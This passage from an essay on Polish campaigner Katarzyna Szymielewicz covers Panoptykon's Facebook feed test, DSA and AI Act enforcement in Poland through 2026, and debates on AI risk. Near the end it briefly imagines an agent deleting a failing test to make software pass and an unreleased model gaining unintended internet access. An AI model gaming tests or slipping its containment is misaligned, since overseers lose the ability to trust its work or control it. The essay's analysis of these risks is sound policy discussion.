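The test is good evidence that the button failed this user. It cannot show how often the button fails others, because Panoptykon chose someone who had already complained and had no second account for comparison. It also does not establish that Facebook knew about her anxiety, since a system that repeats whatever holds a user's attention could produce the same feed without inferring anything about her health. The study did not measure whether the posts made her more anxious. A therapist, Joanna Flis, cited research linking five hours a day on social media to a higher risk of anxiety disorders, but that research concerns time spent online, not posts about illness.

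An earlier case study with Sapieżyński makes a pure accident somewhat less likely. EDRi (2021) published Panoptykon's account of it on 6 October 2021. In that study, which dealt with advertisements, the user could not get rid of disturbing ads by switching off sensitive interests in her settings. Switching them off limited what advertisers could select but did not affect Facebook's own profiling.

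Commenting on the new test, Szymielewicz said that the DSA required the platforms to offer a feed without profiling. It did not require buttons like the one Joanna had used, she said, but a platform that provided them should make them work. The DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms only in late August, after the test, and Panoptykon announced that it would repeat the test. Szymielewicz wanted the Commission to look closely at the effects of recommendation algorithms. She also said that the fight was about whether "we all come out of this social experiment in one piece" (translated from Polish), but one woman's feed is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

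### Convenience, China and responsibility

Szymielewicz's point in the debate with Lyon, that companies sell surveillance as a convenience, depends less on distressing content. She said that people "feel happy" as they stop making active choices and follow suggestions, and she considered this probably much more dangerous for society than state surveillance. Her worry had moved closer to Dukaj's scenario of people who follow a machine's good advice by reflex, but she was still criticising recommendations and targeted advertising. Ten months after the release of ChatGPT, she did not mention generative AI in the published text, although a chatbot that plans someone's holiday and writes his letters fits her description better than an advertisement does. The text is abridged, so a remark about it may have been cut.

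She gave no evidence that people are as passive as she said. Joanna, for example, had noticed what Facebook was doing and spent a week trying to stop it. Lyon agreed with Szymielewicz that companies had made convenience the highest value, and offered himself as an exception. He has no mobile phone and admitted that this inconvenienced others.

The moderator, sociologist Anna Turner, then asked what the West could learn from China. Szymielewicz called comparisons between the two "downright ridiculous". She said China had become a smokescreen for Western problems, and that people used the phrase "we are not China after all" to end a discussion that ought to take place. In her view, Europeans should look at their own authorities, which already took fingerprints at airports, before teaching others about privacy.

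Szymielewicz was too generous about China itself. Relying on researchers she had spoken to, she said that the social credit system was meant to bring people without official identities into society, so that they could borrow, travel or receive benefits. This fits India better, since China has issued identity cards for decades, while Lyon described India's register of 1.4 billion people with iris scans. He also corrected the usual Western picture by explaining that China had no unified scheme and that its various systems mainly rated companies. Szymielewicz suggested that the West might learn from a state strong enough to stop companies like TikTok from making children addicted. She said more than once that she was no fan of Chinese practices, but she did not discuss how a government with that much control over a platform can also use it to silence critics. Her point about the smokescreen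 doesn't depend on any of this, because bad practices in Europe are still bad even if other countries have worse ones.

Turner cited a Eurobarometer survey in which people in most countries said they were themselves responsible for keeping their data safe online. Szymielewicz answered that this was what they had been told. She compared this message to campaigns, paid for by large companies, that urge consumers to use less plastic. A manufacturer can change its packaging with a single decision, while its customers are short of time, money and alternatives. She recommended leaving phones at home or refusing to share one's location. But an expensive phone with better privacy is a luxury, and nobody can use Google's services without giving Google some behavioural data.

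Her position was firmer than in 2019, when she had still considered what users might achieve by organising. Lyon gave another argument for it. Companies build a person's profile partly from his contacts, so even a very careful person cannot protect himself alone.

### When the law should act

Turner also asked whether the law could keep pace with technology, and Szymielewicz replied that it should not try. "The law should never arise before problems are defined", she said, because a state that legislated earlier would be claiming to know better than its citizens, who would see its laws as authoritarian. Weeks or months before, she had asked for strict rules on police AI while saying that she knew of no Polish case involving language models.

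The two statements are compatible if a problem can be defined before a new tool makes it worse. Szymielewicz had plenty of examples of the police and secret services abusing surveillance. Russia had used facial recognition against a protester, and Polish services had used Pegasus, a program that takes over a person's phone, against opposition politicians. Language models would enable the same institutions to do more of this. The GDPR also supports this reading, since its principles are much older than Facebook. She told Lyon that if societies had understood the platforms better, they could have used existing rules to stop them.

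Szymielewicz wanted people to analyse new technologies faster so that legislators would not have to guess. She said it had taken two decades to understand what the platforms were doing, and that spending another two on the next services would not be "a recipe for maintaining freedom".

It is unclear who decides when a problem has been defined. Szymielewicz said that campaigners and hackers had warned about the platforms for years, but few people understood them until Zuboff's book and a Netflix documentary, *The Social Dilemma*, reached a wider public. If a warning from experts is enough, the law could have come much earlier, but if the public has to be convinced first, a company can delay regulation by disputing the problem, as she said the platforms did when they denied that behavioural data was personal.

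Szymielewicz did not apply her principle to dangers that have not yet occurred, so its implications for them have to be inferred. If "defined" meant "already experienced", legislators would have to wait for the first disaster, which makes no sense if people could not recover from it. Her position on police AI requires a looser test, under which someone must be able to explain how the harm would come about, whom it would affect and which safeguard is missing. The risk of a chatbot helping an amateur make a dangerous virus would probably meet this test. A general fear that machines will one day take over would not, at least until researchers could describe how a system might escape control and test parts of that description on existing models.

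Article 34 of the DSA, which she supported, offers a way around the problem. It requires companies to look for foreseeable harms as well as actual ones, so legislators do not need to identify them in advance. A similar duty could require AI developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release. In 2023 she advocated such a procedure only for online platforms.

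## 2024 to 2026: Commentary as the rules take effect, and her place in the debate on AI risk

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a few months after the DSA had begun to apply to smaller platforms as well as the largest ones. Szymielewicz had said in 2023 that everything would depend on consistent enforcement, and she was less confident in Poland than in the European Commission. Her doubts proved well founded, as Poland had no authority with full powers to enforce the DSA until November 2026.

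### Her appearances from 2024 on

In March 2024 Szymielewicz and Joanna Mazur, an assistant professor at the University of Warsaw's Faculty of Management, were the guests on the first episode of a university podcast series about the digital economy and AI. The university's announcement of 6 March, *New podcast series as part of the "360-degree Digital Economy"* (2024), lists the questions for the episode: which algorithms disrupt the web, why platforms show people messages with no basis in reality, and whether the DSA's penalties would change how platforms work. Those penalties can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The announcement does not include the guests' answers.

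Narodowe Centrum Kultury listed her for "Will the world of artificial intelligence hold a place for civil liberties?", a two-hour discussion at the European Solidarity Centre in Gdańsk on 4 June 2025. AI had become the main subject, but organisers choose titles, and the programme does not record what she argued.

Her complaint to Henning in 2024, that the new government was not carrying out the Strasbourg judgment on secret surveillance, was also about enforcement.

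The latest record of Szymielewicz's opinion is the blogger didleth's (2026) one-line summary of one of her LinkedIn posts, in the press review *Prasówka z cyfryzacji 23-30.10.2026* of 30 October 2026. According to the summary, she was worried about how Poland's Centre for Combating Disinformation would treat analysts on the other side of the political divide. The same review cites the centre's head, Paweł Olszewski, who said it would counter Russian narratives, including those that undermine trust in state institutions or in Poland's membership of the EU and NATO.

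The summary omits her reasoning, but a Polish analyst can distrust state institutions or oppose EU membership independently of Russia. The centre's staff will have the difficult task of distinguishing such an analyst from a propagandist who writes much the same thing. A later government will also inherit whatever powers the staff have.

None of these traces shows what Szymielewicz thinks about chatbots, the loosening of the AI Act or Poland's new law on AI.

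### The rules by December 2026

The AI Act is in force, but the Commission moved in November 2025 to delay its full implementation to 2027, and the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments on 16 June 2026. Poland has its own law on AI systems and a supervisory commission, whose chair took office in September 2026. A Polish law in effect since 6 November gives a national authority power to enforce the DSA, but the president has vetoed further rules on blocking content.

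The delay to the AI Act had a practical reason as well as political ones. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council said many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would apply the Act. Her organisation represents the companies that check whether products comply. Without national authorities, she said, those companies could not get official approval, and the system could not fully function. Manufacturers would then struggle to get their products certified. But postponing the duties also relieves pressure on the governments that missed the deadline.

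In *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs argued that the amendments reduce the liability of companies that provide AI systems, and that the EU adopted them under pressure from the United States and American technology companies. The institute expected the amendments to weaken the EU's influence on global standards and possibly to hurt the European businesses they were meant to help.

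Poland's new supervisor is the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints its chair for five years with the consent of the Senate. At a public hearing on 15 September, the candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, answered questions from civil-society organisations, including some about the commission's independence and the safety of elections. She announced that the first inspections would cover software that assesses employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, the national daily Rzeczpospolita reported in *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). But her priority would be regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The Sejm appointed her three days after the hearing. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026), she wanted the commission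 to deal first with the labelling of deepfakes and to provide reliable information about AI incidents.

The question about independence was fair, because Krzypkowska had been a department director at the Ministry of Digital Affairs as recently as October 2025. Her five-year term gives her some protection, since it is longer than a parliamentary term. In 2023 Szymielewicz called Poland's data-protection authority politicised, short of resources and ineffective. It is too early to say whether the new commission will deserve the same criticism.

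Poland had more difficulty implementing the DSA. President Nawrocki vetoed the bill that had been awaiting his signature in January, and the government split its contents into two bills. Rzeczpospolita's *Blokowanie treści w internecie* (2026) explained in July that one dealt mainly with the powers of the authorities and the other with procedures for blocking and unblocking content. Nawrocki signed the first in September. Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026) reported that the law makes the head of UKE, the telecommunications regulator, Poland's coordinator for digital services and allows Poland to penalise platforms. By 19 November he had vetoed another bill, apparently the second of the two.

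Users can now complain to UKE, but this will not automatically unblock an account or restore a deleted post. Ewelina Żak, who heads the responsible department, said in Rzeczpospolita's *Platformy społecznościowe już nie będą bezkarne* (2026) that a complaint would let the office examine whether a platform was obeying the DSA. Joanna, the Facebook user in Panoptykon's test, could therefore report that the button for hiding posts does not work. Because Meta's European headquarters are in Ireland, UKE would probably have to pass her complaint to the Irish regulator or leave the matter to the Commission.

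Commentators disagreed about how much Poland lost through the latest veto. In WirtualneMedia.pl's *Brzoska ocenił weto prezydenta ws. DSA* (2026), the businessman Rafał Brzoska thought the bill would have changed little because it did not solve the problem of fraudulent advertisements, for which he said platforms bear no financial liability. Two lawyers, Kozak and Giza (2026), conceded in *Ekspertki o decyzji prezydenta* that the rules were imperfect but thought they would have started a system for dealing with the most blatant abuses.

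Both assessments can be right. A procedure for blocking an illegal post helps the person it harms, but does not make the platform pay for carrying a scam. It also does not change how the platform ranks legal posts, and Szymielewicz had criticised ranking since at least 2021. Maciej Szpunar, First Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice, made a similar point in July. He said in Rzeczpospolita's *Prof. Maciej Szpunar* (2026) that because an algorithm decides which information a person sees, one could paradoxically speak of the algorithm's freedom of speech instead of the user's.

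### Responsibility and control

It is unclear whether Szymielewicz has commented since 2023 on extinction warnings, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pauses in AI development. In 2019 she said she felt no fatalism about AI destroying mankind, but that remark is too old and too brief to represent her position in 2026.

In a 30 September interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Krzypkowska said that there are people behind AI's black boxes, so nobody should shift responsibility onto the technology. She described talk of AI agents taking control as "clear anthropomorphisation" (translated from Polish), because people write today's agent systems. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web, writing code and running it.

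A few days later, Bychawska-Siniarska and Nowicki (2026), two experts from Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, used a more everyday comparison in *„Gdy mówimy, że AI coś zrobiła, zagraża to naszym prawom”*. They wrote that if someone uses a hammer to hit a person instead of a nail, the user is responsible, not the hammer. They thought people were forgetting this obvious point when they talked about AI.

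This is a sound rule about responsibility. A bank that refuses someone a loan should not be able to blame its model. But the comparison with a hammer is less useful for thinking about control. Programmers write an agent's instructions and decide which files and websites it may use, but they did not write most of the model's behaviour, which it learned in training. An agent asked to make software pass its tests may delete the test that fails. The company that deployed it is still responsible, even if nobody foresaw the deletion or could have stopped it in time.

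Jakub Growiec, an economist at the Warsaw School of Economics and an adviser to Poland's central bank, is much more worried about where AI is heading. His *Świat ery AGI* (June 2025) considers what would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. Growiec allows that machines could produce plenty for everyone, but he thinks darker outcomes are more likely: a humanity divided into castes, technological neocolonialism, extreme inequality, or digital dictatorships run by AGI.

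Machines would have to govern only in the dictatorships. The other outcomes could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want, if few people own it and the rest have nothing left to bargain with. This part of Growiec's warning is close to Szymielewicz's 2019 objection to an economy in which profit is the only value, though he was describing a far larger change.

### Present-day harms or catastrophe first

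The Canadian writer Cory Doctorow argued for attention to existing problems in *Krytyka Polityczna*, a Polish left-wing magazine, on 13 March 2024. Doctorow (2024), *Zwalnia, pozbawia mieszkań, szpieguje pracowników*, says in its introduction that when the heads of AI companies explain how seriously they take some hypothetical danger, readers should check what they have already done about long-standing problems.

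Doctorow's test is a good check on sincerity, but the case for putting present-day harms first depends more on being able to learn whether a measure has worked, and it holds even if everyone is sincere. Suppose a shop uses software that scores its cashiers' moods, which the AI Act already bans at work except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector can read the contract, talk to the cashiers, order the shop to stop and return a month later to see whether it has. Nobody can check in the same way whether a measure has reduced the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. A new regulator also has limited staff, and Krzypkowska's commission was receiving its first complaints by the end of September. More will probably follow, since almost 40% of Poles were using AI by October, according to an item in didleth's press review.

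People who fear catastrophe can answer that learning from mistakes works only if someone survives them. They can also argue that if advanced AI had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, which would justify a great deal of precaution even if the disaster probably never happened. The 1% is the weak point, because with a chance of one in a million, the expected number falls to 8,000 and the cashiers' complaints look much more urgent. The argument therefore needs evidence that the danger is more than a remote possibility.

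Some of that evidence may arise where no regulator is looking. For example, an unreleased model might gain unintended access to the internet. Its developer might then pause training, fix the containment and resume without telling anyone outside the company.

Such a failure would not prove that the model was trying to escape, and it would be weak evidence about the probability of extinction. But a regulator that waits for complaints would have nothing to act on, because a research model has no customers to complain. The AI Act would not help much either, because it largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The best reply to the advice to deal with existing harms first is that the institutions that handle a cashier's complaint well may never hear about a failure inside a laboratory.

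Those who put present-day harms first can use the same example, because the developer alone would decide when to stop, what to repair and when to resume. In 2021 Szymielewicz objected that Zuckerberg made decisions of public importance inside a company where nobody else could question them. Her objection applies even more strongly here, and it supports outside supervision of AI laboratories regardless of which danger one fears more.

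The two priorities still compete for money and political attention, and many remedies serve only one of them, such as pausing training to contain a research model or banning software that scores the cashiers' moods. It makes sense for the Polish commission to start with emotion software and "undressing" apps, because it can inspect both and has little influence over laboratories in California. The EU and the United States have more influence over those laboratories, so they have less excuse for leaving the matter to the developers.

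Military AI is harder to assign to either side. In its unsigned article on Palantir, the Panoptykon Foundation described the planned Polish version of Maven, a system that combines battlefield data partly to shorten the time between detecting a target and deciding to strike. The Internal Security Agency had told journalists that it had neither produced nor received any security assessment of Palantir or Maven since December 2023. Panoptykon reminded readers that the Polish state had never fully controlled Pegasus and that its Israeli maker could have obtained the data. Gawkowski demanded an audit before the army signed a contract. Such an audit would cover who can see the data, who decides how the army may use them, and how the supplier installs updates. It should also check whether officers have enough time to reject a target they doubt.
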